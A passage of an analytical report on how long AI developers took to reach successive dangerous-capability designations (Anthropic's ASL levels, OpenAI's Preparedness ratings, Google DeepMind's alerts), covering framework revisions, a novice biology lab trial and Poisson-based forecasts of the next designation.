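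A publication date is a poor starting point because it depends on when a company finishes writing its policy, not on a change in its models. When Anthropic (2023) introduced its scale, it said that current models, including Claude, "appear to be ASL-2". An ASL-2 model might, for example, give instructions for making a biological weapon, but they would be too unreliable to be useful or would contain nothing that a search engine could not provide. If Anthropic was right, at least 611 days passed between the first ASL-2 model and Anthropic's first ASL-3 designation.

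Google DeepMind's starting date is also problematic because the company had not finished implementing its framework. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models" and set a target of early 2025 for full implementation. The end of 2024 was 228 days after 17 May, so more than half of the 441 days had passed before the target period began.

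The intervals also depend on which designation counts as the end point. OpenAI gave its first Medium rating, to GPT-4o for persuasion, 234 days after publishing its framework, and its first Medium rating for CBRN after 269 days. High is the better match for ASL-3, because OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the company to release a model that it still rated Medium after adding safeguards, but not one that it still rated High. Google DeepMind's figure of 441 days is only for weapons. Its first alert in any domain, for cyberattacks, probably came after 346 days, and after 357 at the latest.

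Each new version of a framework offers yet another place to start:

| Version | In effect or published | Designation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised policy | 15 October 2024 | Claude Opus 4 | 219 |
| Anthropic's version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8 |
| OpenAI's second framework | 15 April 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 93 |
| Google DeepMind's version 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 178 |

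Anthropic's interval can thus be 611, 219 or 8 days. The 8-day interval starts from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when the company made the designation. It shows how old that version was but is unrelated to how fast the models improved.

Counting from each company's original framework still shows how long the company had been publicly committed to stricter safeguards before it first applied them.

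### From one level to the next at one developer

Measuring the time between levels requires a company that reached two successive levels in the same domain, with a known date for when it first reached each. OpenAI's biology ratings appear to be the only example from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium on 12 September 2024 and ChatGPT agent High on 17 July 2025, 308 days later. The agent was the first OpenAI model at that level, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*.

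The two levels form a natural sequence, since Medium concerned help for experts and High concerns help for novices. In 2024, OpenAI said that the ability to help experts "may provide a leading indicator of future developments". If so, the Medium rating gave 308 days' warning of the High rating. OpenAI called the domain CBRN in 2024 and biological and chemical in 2025, but this matters little. It had focused its CBRN tests on biology because it considered the barriers to causing a catastrophe lowest there.

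OpenAI changed its rating scale during the 308 days between its ratings of o1-preview and ChatGPT agent. On 15 April 2025, 215 days into the interval, it replaced its framework, abolishing the Medium level and rewording the definition of High. ChatGPT agent could also search the web, which o1-preview could not, and this may account for some of the difference between the two ratings.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which it considered below High, 216 days after o1-preview. If that judgment and the later High designation were both right, OpenAI's released models reached High between 216 and 308 days after o1-preview.

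Measuring from a repeated designation would give a shorter interval. For example, 142 days passed between the Medium rating for deep research on 25 February and the High designation in July. But a repeat shows only that the company released another model at the same level. OpenAI applied High again 21 days after ChatGPT agent, in its *GPT-5 System Card*. Anthropic released its next three large ASL-3 models at intervals of 75, 55 and 56 days. These figures describe release schedules, and combining them with the intervals between first designations at each level would greatly understate the time between levels.

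Anthropic's 611 days do not count as a second example, even though ASL-2 and ASL-3 are successive levels, because Anthropic never gave a date for when a model first reached ASL-2. The record could also be missing a designation, because companies don't publish safety reports for every model. Fortune reported that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

### By kind of statement

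All the intervals so far count a precautionary designation as reaching a level, but not everyone accepts this. One play-money prediction market was on whether misuse or autonomous action would be the first risk to bring an Anthropic model to ASL-3. Its creator planned to settle it on the first clear public disclosure that Anthropic had trained a model and found that it qualified.

After Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, a trader asked whether the announcement settled the market. The market's creator thought it did not, because the designation was only provisional. On 24 November 2025 the creator proposed settling the market on Claude Opus 4.5 instead and gave other users 24 hours to object. Anthropic had written in that model's system card that it had "determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate", which the creator found much clearer than Anthropic's earlier statements.

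Choosing Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4 moves the event 186 days later, which lengthens the interval since Anthropic's framework from 611 days to 797. This was one person's reading in a small market, where the most successful trader made 219 units of play money. The market's creator had good reason to reject Opus 4 under the market's rules, but the case for Opus 4.5 is weaker. The sentence from Opus 4.5's system card is about safeguards, and Anthropic could find those appropriate without finding that the model had the capability.

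On a stricter reading, neither statement qualifies, and Anthropic's interval had not ended by 31 December 2025, 834 days after it published its scale. That reading would also exclude OpenAI's designations of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, because OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence in both cases. It would exclude all of Google DeepMind's alerts too, because the company did not conclude that any of those models had reached a CCL.

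### Which count fits which question

Counting across developers shows how closely rival companies follow one another. Counting from the framework shows how long a policy existed before the company first had to act on it. Only a count within one developer and domain shows how long one level lasts before the next. All of these counts also depend on the kind of statement used as the end point. A precautionary designation marks when stricter safeguards began, but not when a developer concluded that a model had a dangerous capability.

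Predicting the next threshold requires the intervals within a single developer and domain, which have the least data. By the end of 2025, no developer had moved from one of the higher levels to the next in any domain. Anthropic had not moved from ASL-3 to ASL-4, OpenAI from High to Critical, or Google DeepMind from an alert to a CCL. The table shows how long each had gone without doing so, as well as OpenAI's unfinished intervals from Medium.

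| Developer and domain | First designation | Next level | Days without it by 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN | ASL-3, 22 May 2025 | ASL-4 | 223 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High, 17 July 2025 | Critical | 167 |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Alert, 28 April 2025 (probable) | Cyber Uplift 1 | 247 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Alert, 1 August 2025 | CBRN Uplift 1 | 152, though its next leading model fell below the alert threshold |
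| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Medium, 25 February 2025 | High | 309 |
| OpenAI, model autonomy | Medium, 31 January 2025 | High | 334 |
| OpenAI, persuasion | Medium, 8 August 2024 | High | 250, until OpenAI dropped the area on 15 April 2025 |

The count for model autonomy is based on the assumption that AI self-improvement, an area in the 2025 framework, is its successor. This is reasonable because OpenAI (2025) had already said that a High rating for autonomy would require skill at the kind of real-world machine learning research relevant to self-improvement. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had not declared any model High by the end of 2025, 309 days after its first Medium rating. That is one day longer than it took to go from Medium to High in biology.

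## What decides the date on which a designation is made?

The intervals counted so far run from one public statement to another. The moment that matters for safety is when a model first has the dangerous capability, but nobody observes it directly. A company may designate a model weeks or months after that moment because it waits for a product launch. It may also designate a model that lacks the capability because its tests are inconclusive. Rewording a level can also change the date, even if the models stay the same.

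### Launch dates

Developers usually assign a level when they launch a model. Google DeepMind, for example, assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside the company and repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version seems meaningfully more capable. The crossing may therefore have occurred at any time between the launch of the last model that the company judged to be below the level and the launch of the model that received the designation.

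For Anthropic, this period runs 87 days, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. For OpenAI, it runs 92 days, from o3 on 16 April to ChatGPT agent on 17 July. If the crossing was equally likely on any day in the period, the expected delay before the designation is half the length of the period, or about 44 days for Anthropic and 46 for OpenAI.

Errors this large can exceed the shorter intervals. The designations of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were 56 days apart, but OpenAI's crossing could have come as much as 36 days before Anthropic's (16 April against 22 May 2025) or 143 days after it (17 July against 24 February 2025). OpenAI's interval from Medium to High is less affected. The company rated GPT-4o Low for CBRN risk on 8 August 2024 and o1-preview Medium on 12 September, so the crossing into Medium fell within those 35 days. The crossings into Medium and High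 were therefore between 216 days (12 September 2024 to 16 April 2025) and 343 days (8 August 2024 to 17 July 2025) apart, compared with 308 days between the designations.

These limits depend on the doubtful assumption that the company had no stronger model in development when it released the weaker one. Outside testers had early versions of o1 more than a month before OpenAI released it, so an unreleased model may cross a threshold before the company releases its weaker predecessor.

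Regular testing limits the delay only loosely. Under the policy in force when it launched Opus 4, Anthropic had to run a full assessment once a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one it had fully tested, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. At Anthropic's estimated growth rate of 11.8 times a year, a fourfold increase takes log 4 ÷ log 11.8 = 0.56 years, or about 205 days. Either rule therefore allowed about half a year between assessments.

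Anthropic also promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post on the October 2024 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that this could cause further delay. If the company checked every two months, for instance, one check might fall at five and a half months, before an assessment was due, and the next at seven and a half.

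Publishing a designation can add several more weeks. OpenAI put deep research on sale 23 days before the date on its system card, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 to 45 days before it reported the cyber alert.

### Was o3 already High?

The start date of OpenAI's 92-day period is only as reliable as the company's finding that o3 was below High. Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviews AI companies' safety claims, concluded that ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. In his view, OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in o3 either. o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI had never explained why a model that could do this would not meaningfully help a novice.

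If he is right, the crossing came before 16 April. OpenAI's previous rating in this domain was Medium, given to GPT-4.5 on 27 February, 48 days before o3. If the crossing fell between those dates, OpenAI made its designation 92 to 140 days late.

There are reasons to doubt this. A model that answers virologists' questions well may be of little use to a person who does not know what to ask. OpenAI also had some evidence that the two models differed, because the agent beat o3 on SecureBio's ten very hard questions, though those questions favoured a model that is good at searching. Two models with similar scores could also both fall short of High. But the similar scores make a large jump in capability between April and July unlikely, so the date of the designation probably owes more to OpenAI's judgment than to a sudden change in its models.

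### When tests stop ruling danger out

Under the policy that applied to Opus 4, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning improvements to a finished model such as fine-tuning or better tools. If Anthropic could not show this, the model counted as having passed the threshold. A designation therefore marks the day the company's case for safety failed, which can happen without proof that the model is dangerous.

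The date therefore depends partly on how hard the tests are. A company can keep ruling out the threshold while its model still fails a difficult test, but has to act sooner if its tests have become too easy. Anthropic's first policy required the company to pause if a model passed a warning score, until it had better safeguards or a better test with a higher ceiling. Adopting a better test would have postponed the designation.

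Similar doubts can lead to different decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4, so it activated ASL-3. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out its lower threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, and published a report on the model's potential for sabotage as an extra precaution. Anthropic may have had good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but a somewhat more cautious company could have made a designation in February, and a somewhat less cautious one could have left Opus 4 under ASL-2.

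Anthropic decided on the stronger protections for Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them. If it had launched Opus 4 a month later, the first ASL-3 designation would also have come a month later.

### How hard the testers try

A test measures only what testers manage to draw out of a model, a process called elicitation. Better prompts, more attempts or further fine-tuning can raise a model's score without any change to its basic training.

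In 2024, Anthropic's teams informally estimated the chance that its Claude 3 models would pass the company's warning scores, called yellow lines, after three more months of this work and no additional pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training). The estimates were about 30% for autonomy, about 30% for at least one of the CBRN lines, and 5% for cyberattacks. An employee explains in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that a yellow line marks the point at which the company can no longer rule out the dangerous capability, and so lies below the capability itself.

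The percentages were rough. A contributor to the estimate cautioned against putting much confidence in the 30%, and had been thinking partly of lines that Anthropic had not yet drawn. Still, Anthropic thought there was a substantial chance that the same model, tested twice about 90 days apart, would fall on different sides of a warning line.

Weak elicitation delays a designation. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but it thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. The LessWrong post disputes this, because Anthropic's own report on Claude 3 said the company expected that it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities". An Anthropic employee replied that the shortfall was significant but didn't matter because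 the models were far enough from the thresholds. The post's author agreed that better elicitation would probably not have taken the models over a threshold in that round. The same shortfall would matter much more for a model as close to the threshold as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The thresholds for biological weapons concern what people with little training can do with a model's help, and the most direct test is to put such people in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this type in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5 were designated during that time.

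The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet without AI (76 people) or the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The task that produced virus particles used a modified virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein.

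Staff gave participants goals but no protocols, and participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The models included Claude Opus 4 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once they came out. All of the models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

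The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) did, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

The secondary results were somewhat more favourable to AI:

- In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference.
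- The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.
- The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- In an analysis they chose after seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74, a reduction, to 2.62.

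AI helped least with assembling DNA, where the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

The trial weakens the case that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a large advantage, but it does not show that they gave none. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the actual rates were so low that the trial lost much of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled them, it would have done so 73% of the time.

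The comparison with Anthropic's threshold is also imperfect. In the definition that *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, the attacker has funding and up to a year, whereas participants had 156 hours (39 × 4). They also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process. More time might have helped the AI group especially, since its members tended to get further through the steps. The harder conditions of a real attack could have reduced success in both groups.

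Anthropic had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable in its own trial of written plans. The upper end of the range for a typical laboratory task, 2.62, is just below that. But Anthropic's trial compared scores for plans, while the laboratory trial compared success rates, so this does not prove that Opus 4 was below CBRN-3.

The trial's list of models used does not include ChatGPT agent, so the trial does not directly test OpenAI's first High designation. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because novices may become better at using AI and other developers may build easier-to-use tools around the models.

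Waiting for evidence of this quality can shift the date of a designation more than any launch schedule does. The trial ended 92 days after Anthropic designated Opus 4, and its results came out on 18 February 2026, 272 days after the designation. A company that insisted on such a trial would have decided three to nine months later, and with results like these it might not have made a designation at all.

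### Changes to the scales

All three companies redefined levels between designations, so the intervals affected by each revision mean little.

| Date | Developer | Change | Intervals affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Removed autonomy as a trigger for ASL-3 and narrowed the weapons trigger | 611 days from framework to Claude Opus 4 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Replaced two biology levels with one for CBRN weapons | 441 days from framework to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
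| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped Low and Medium, reworded High | 577 days from framework to ChatGPT agent; 308 days from Medium to High; unfinished counts from Medium |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Made levels depend on additional expected harm | Unfinished counts from the 2025 alerts to a CCL |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Stopped defining future levels as ASLs | Unfinished count from ASL-3 to ASL-4 |
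| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added Tracked Capability Levels below the CCLs | Any count from a 2025 alert to one of the new levels |

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, a model qualified for ASL-3 if it met either of two standards. It met the misuse standard if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberately caused catastrophe, whether by spreading an ability to more people, lowering costs or making new methods of attack possible. It met the early autonomy standard if it had a 50% success rate on tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. A model also qualified if it could reach either standard after extra work costing less than 1% of what its training cost.

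Anthropic removed the autonomy route in October 2024, 392 days after it published the policy, saying it no longer believed that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards. A model with those abilities would now lead to more tests and faster preparation, but not to an ASL-3 designation. Anthropic also narrowed the misuse route to weapons-related help for people with a basic scientific education. A model that helped only experts find new methods of attack could have reached ASL-3 under the 2023 wording, but did not meet the new definition.

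Critics disagreed about whether this was a retreat. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reports that a member of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, considered the new policy weaker and vaguer. The post agrees that the threshold for autonomy and AI research became much higher, but considers the weapons threshold mostly no weaker, though it might leave out moderately sophisticated attackers. The weapons threshold that Anthropic applied to Opus 4 was in force for only the last 219 of the 611 days from the framework to Opus 4, so the 611 days do not measure progress toward a fixed target.

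The October revision also changed how Anthropic decided that a model was near a threshold. The 2023 policy called for a buffer, so that a warning would come before a model was within a sixfold increase in effective compute of the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the buffer because it did not consider the science of evaluation mature enough to predict one precisely. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. At the growth rate used above, a sixfold increase takes about 265 days, so removing the buffer could have moved a later designation by months.

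Anthropic then made two smaller amendments shortly before launching Opus 4. On 31 March 2025, 52 days before the launch, it added CBRN-4 and dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. On 14 May it excluded company insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. The second change made the safeguards easier to complete but did not change the capability threshold.

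After Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite, the interval that began with ASL-3 no longer has a defined end point. It had reached 223 days at the end of 2025. Anthropic still uses ASL-3 as a name for its existing protections, but for future capabilities it now describes the argument a developer would have to make instead of listing the controls for an ASL-4. The nearest substitute for an ASL-4 designation is a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which a model reaches if it can replace the specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whose expertise is now the main barrier to making them.

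This test differs from CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to a state programme with moderate resources. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and the team it covers need not belong to a state. Anthropic revised the wording of the new threshold again on 26 May 2026, a year and four days after it designated Opus 4. The latest version that Anthropic listed in December was still 3.4, from July.

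OpenAI's revision of 15 April 2025 affected both ends of the only completed interval from one level to the next, Medium to High. In the 2023 version, a model could reach High for CBRN risk if it helped anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new one. OpenAI kept the first criterion at High, left new threats developed by experts to Critical, and limited the category to biological and chemical weapons.

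For ChatGPT agent, the change probably made little difference. The case for High concerned novices and biology, which both versions cover, and OpenAI's outside experts found that the agent gave no significant help in devising new threats. The 308 days are therefore still a usable rough figure. The unfinished intervals from Medium in cybersecurity and model autonomy are less usable because they begin at a level that no longer exists and may end at a High that OpenAI has redefined since they began. The count from ChatGPT agent to Critical avoids this problem, at least until OpenAI revises its framework again, because both levels belong to the 2025 version.

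Google DeepMind merged its two biology levels 263 days after publishing its framework, and changed its levels again 52 days after the Deep Think alert. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had sharpened its definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest treatment. They added that the company continues to apply safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level, so a model without a designation can still have safeguards.

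Google DeepMind also changed its cyber level. In the spring of 2025, a model reached the level if it could cut the cost of a major attack to a tenth or less. Under the 2026 version, a model must help with such attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. A model could meet the first definition but not the second if good defences kept the expected harm down. The time from the first cyber alert to this level therefore no longer measures progress toward one fixed ability.

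Google DeepMind can also change its alert thresholds. It may do so if a model triggers an alert but the company finds the model still far from the CCL, or if models improve too fast for the existing margin. A score that triggers an alert one year might therefore not trigger one the next.

The Tracked Capability Levels of April 2026 could also be confused with alerts. They cover models that could cause "significant but not severe harm", and Google has set one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, distinguishes the two. An alert means that a model may be approaching a CCL, whereas a tracked level is a lesser capability that the model already has. A model that reached the tracked level for CBRN weapons in 2026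 would therefore not end the interval that began with the Deep Think alert. The post also criticises Google for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, so an outsider cannot tell how far the tracked level for CBRN weapons is from the CCL.

### Why three companies acted within 71 days

The exact order and spacing need no special explanation, because the 71 days between the designations of Opus 4 and Deep Think are shorter than any of the periods in which the crossings could have occurred. The remaining question is why all three companies reached this point in the same few months.

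One possibility is that the three companies' models improved together. Anthropic and OpenAI both warned in February that their models were nearing the threshold, well before anyone made a designation. The later models also improved in similar ways. Opus 4 gained most on long virology tasks, ChatGPT agent on finding and combining sources, and Deep Think on planning. Outside testers described some of what they saw in Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent as qualitatively new. The companies train their models with similar methods, so similar abilities might well appear at about the same time.

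The other possibility is that the companies became cautious at the same time. They had similar rules, and each made its designation out of doubt, without proof that its model had reached the threshold. Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL, ChatGPT agent scored much like o3, and the laboratory trial found no large advantage for novices. If all three models had made a clear leap in capability, at least one of these findings should have been different.

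The companies also drew on some of the same advisers. Anthropic consulted SecureBio about how an attacker might proceed and which steps would be hardest, and SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. Anthropic also drew on a meeting of experts organised by the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies belong. Shared advisers can spread mistakes as well as good information. If they overestimate how much a well-written protocol helps a beginner, every company that relies on them will act too early.

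Companies' use of similar tests could have the same effect. Both Anthropic and OpenAI used virology questions on which their earlier models had already beaten the human average. Once a company's model passes such a test, the company can no longer use it to rule out danger, and its rivals lose that option at about the same time. But this is only partly an alternative to a real advance, since the models' improvement made the tests too easy.

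Rivals' announcements may also affect the date. Once Anthropic had designated a model and kept selling it, OpenAI and Google could expect less embarrassment from doing the same, and perhaps more criticism for staying silent. The companies pay attention to one another's policies. Google DeepMind, for example, lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's among the works that inform its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy will probably affect what other companies do, and expresses concern that they will use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Companies could also copy one another's precautions.

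For 2025, though, the idea that developers imitated one another is a conjecture. OpenAI published its warning 86 days before Anthropic designated Opus 4, so it was already concerned before it had Anthropic's example. Google had its own reason to test Deep Think closely, because the model worked so differently from its predecessors, and Google relied largely on the judgment of 15 experts.

The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Steady progress had brought all three companies' models close to the threshold by early 2025, which is why the designations came that year rather than in 2024 or 2027. Each company's caution and launch dates then determined which model it designated and in which week. There is little evidence that the models' capabilities suddenly jumped together between May and August, and a company with slightly different tests or tolerance for doubt could have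 made its designation in April or waited until winter.

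## How much can so few intervals say about the next one?

Anthropic moved a model up a level once between publishing its scale and the end of 2025. That single event rules out a pace as fast as a new level every month, but it is compatible with average spacings from about five months to about 90 years. OpenAI's biology ratings provide two events, and pooling the three companies gives slightly more, though with complications. The methods for drawing conclusions from such small counts are old, and most need only a calculator.

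### Designations at a constant average rate

The simplest model, a Poisson process, assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate, λ. The chance of no event in t days is then e^(−λt). If designations came every 600 days on average, 37% of gaps would last longer than 600 days, 5% longer than 1,800 days, and 5% less than 31 days. Gaps therefore vary widely even when the average rate stays the same. Under this model, an event is also as likely next month if the last one came yesterday as if it came three years ago.

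The true rate of designations is unknown and must be estimated from the count. Anthropic made one higher designation in the 834 days from 19 September 2023 to 31 December 2025. If the true mean spacing were 100 days, the expected number would be 8.34, and the chance of seeing one or none would be 0.2%. Even if the mean were 30 years, the chance of at least one designation in 834 days would be about 7%.

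The exact 95% range excludes only the rates that make the observed count improbably low or improbably high, with a 2.5% limit on each side. Let μ be the expected number of events in the whole period T, so that μ = λT. With one event observed, the limits come from two equations:

- At the fastest rate, the chance of one event or none is 2.5%, so e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025 and μ = 5.5716.
- At the slowest rate, the chance of at least one event is 2.5%, so 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025 and μ = 0.0253.

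Dividing 834 days by these numbers gives mean spacings of 150 days (about five months) and 32,964 days (about 90 years).

Garwood's *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution* tabulates limits for the mean of a Poisson distribution. For k events, the lower limit is half the 2.5% point of a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5% point of one with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom. A spreadsheet can calculate both. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists the values for small counts, and the last column below applies them to a period of 834 days.

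| Events seen (k) | 95% range for the expected number | Upper limit ÷ lower limit | Mean spacing over 834 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | No limit | At least 226 days |
| 1 | 0.0253 to 5.57 | 220 | 150 days to 90 years |
| 2 | 0.242 to 7.22 | 30 | 115 days to 9.4 years |
| 3 | 0.619 to 8.77 | 14 | 95 days to 3.7 years |
| 6 | 2.20 to 13.06 | 5.9 | 64 days to 1 year |

A second event cuts the ratio between the upper and lower limits from 220 to 30, but later events reduce it less. Even with Garwood's narrower 90% limits, it takes about 25 events to bring the upper limit down to twice the lower one. At one event every 834 days, a single company would need 57 years to produce that many.

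OpenAI's record in biology is somewhat more informative. The company made its first Medium and first High designations in the 744 days from its framework's publication to the end of 2025, which implies a mean spacing of between 103 days and 8.4 years.

The short end of Anthropic's range is more reliable than the long end. McMaster University also lists limits from an approximate method named after Pearson, which for one event run from 0.1765 to 5.6649 and give a mean spacing of 147 days to 13 years. Both methods put the short end at about five months, but their long ends differ by a factor of seven. The 90-year figure is therefore best read as a sign that one event barely limits how long the mean spacing could be, rather than as a serious possibility for AI.

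The 95% describes how often, over many uses, the method gives a range that contains the true rate. As Garwood pointed out, one cannot tell on which occasions it has failed. In *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, Porter (2025) compares the main alternatives for physicists and recommends Garwood's limits, but stresses that they only describe a measurement. To say how probable a particular rate is, one has to start with a degree of belief about it, which may differ from person to person.

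### From the rate to the next date

A forecast of the next designation needs such a starting belief, which statisticians call a prior. The traditional prior leads to Laplace's rule of succession: after S successes in T trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (S + 1) ÷ (T + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show that the rule gives inconsistent answers for events spread over time, because the result depends on how the time is divided into trials. If ten years pass without an earthquake, treating the decade as one trial gives a two-thirds chance that the next decade will be quiet too, while treating it as ten one-year trials gives 11 ÷ 21, or 52%.

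One solution is to weight each possible rate of designations, λ, in proportion to 1/λ. This prior treats a mean spacing of 10 to 100 days as being as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 days, and it gives the same forecast whether one measures intervals in days or months.

With one event, the forecast takes three steps. The chance of seeing one event in T days is proportional to λ × e^(−λT). Multiplying by the prior, 1/λ, cancels the first λ and leaves a weight of e^(−λT) on each rate. At any given rate, the chance of t more days without an event is e^(−λt), and averaging this over all the weighted rates gives

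chance of waiting longer than t = (1 ÷ (T + t)) ÷ (1 ÷ T) = T ÷ (T + t).

Each additional event multiplies the weights by another λ, and the general rule becomes (T ÷ (T + t)) to the power k.

When k is 1, the chance falls to one half at t = T, so the median wait equals the time already observed. If T is a completed gap and the next gap comes from the same process, each is equally likely to be the longer one. Without prior information about the scale, seeing the first gap doesn't change those odds. The median falls to 0.41T with two events and 0.26T with three.

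Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, 611 days after publishing its scale. The rule therefore gave even odds that the next level would come within another 611 days, by 23 January 2027. By the end of 2025, a further 223 days had passed without a new level. This increased T to 834 days and delayed the median date by 446 days, to 13 April 2028.

The expected wait for the next designation grows as quiet days pass, because the forecaster does not know the rate and each quiet day makes a slow rate more plausible. If the rate were known, the time already waited would make no difference, since the model assumes a constant rate. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) examines this tendency for things that have lasted longer to have longer futures, and shows that it arises even when the rate of failure is constant, as long as that rate is uncertain.

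The forecast is also very wide. At the end of 2025, the middle half of the distribution ran from 278 days to 2,502 days, or nearly seven years. When k is 1, the distribution has no finite average because very long waits are too likely.

The choice of prior changes the answer a good deal. Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one imaginary event to the count, partly because the formula would otherwise give an event that had never happened no chance of ever happening. The added event raises the exponent to k + 1 when the observation period is fixed in advance. They acknowledge that it makes forecasts aggressive, meaning that events appear more likely. The table shows what three common priors imply for Anthropic from 31 December 2025.

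| Prior weight on each rate | Exponent | Chance of a higher level within 365 days | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/λ | 1 | 30% | 834 days |
| 1/√λ (the Jeffreys prior) | 1.5 | 42% | 490 days |
| Equal for all rates, the same as adding one imaginary event | 2 | 52% | 345 days |

All three are meant to express ignorance, but their medians differ by more than a year. With only one real event in the data, an imaginary event has as much weight in the estimate as the real one.

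A forecaster may also use other knowledge. Davidson (2021) did this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to forecast artificial general intelligence. According to Sevilla and Erdil, he used comparable earlier cases to set the starting probability. They consider such methods better when the background information exists.

For Anthropic's levels, a forecast would depend mostly on background information. Suppose one person expects a new level about once a year, and holds that view as firmly as if they had seen three events in three years. Before seeing Anthropic's record, they would put the chance of an event within a year at 1 − (1,095 ÷ 1,460)³, or 58%. Adding Anthropic's one event in 834 days lowers this to 1 − (1,929 ÷ 2,294)⁴, or 50%. For a person who is equally sure of one level every two years, the chance is 37% both before and after seeing the record.

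### Are the gaps getting shorter?

If AI progress is speeding up, later gaps should tend to be shorter than earlier ones. But a short gap will often follow a long one by chance, and we can use the constant-rate model to calculate how often.

Suppose the second of two gaps lasts y days. The chance that the first lasted at least r times as long is e^(−λry), and averaging over all possible values of y gives

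λ ÷ (λ + λr) = 1 ÷ (1 + r).

The test doesn't require knowing the rate, because the rate cancels. If the rate is constant, a threefold or greater shortening (r = 3) happens by chance 25% of the time. A ninefold or greater shortening happens 10% of the time, and a nineteenfold or greater one happens 5% of the time, which is the conventional threshold for statistical significance. To reach that threshold, a gap of 611 days would have to be followed by one of 32 days or less.

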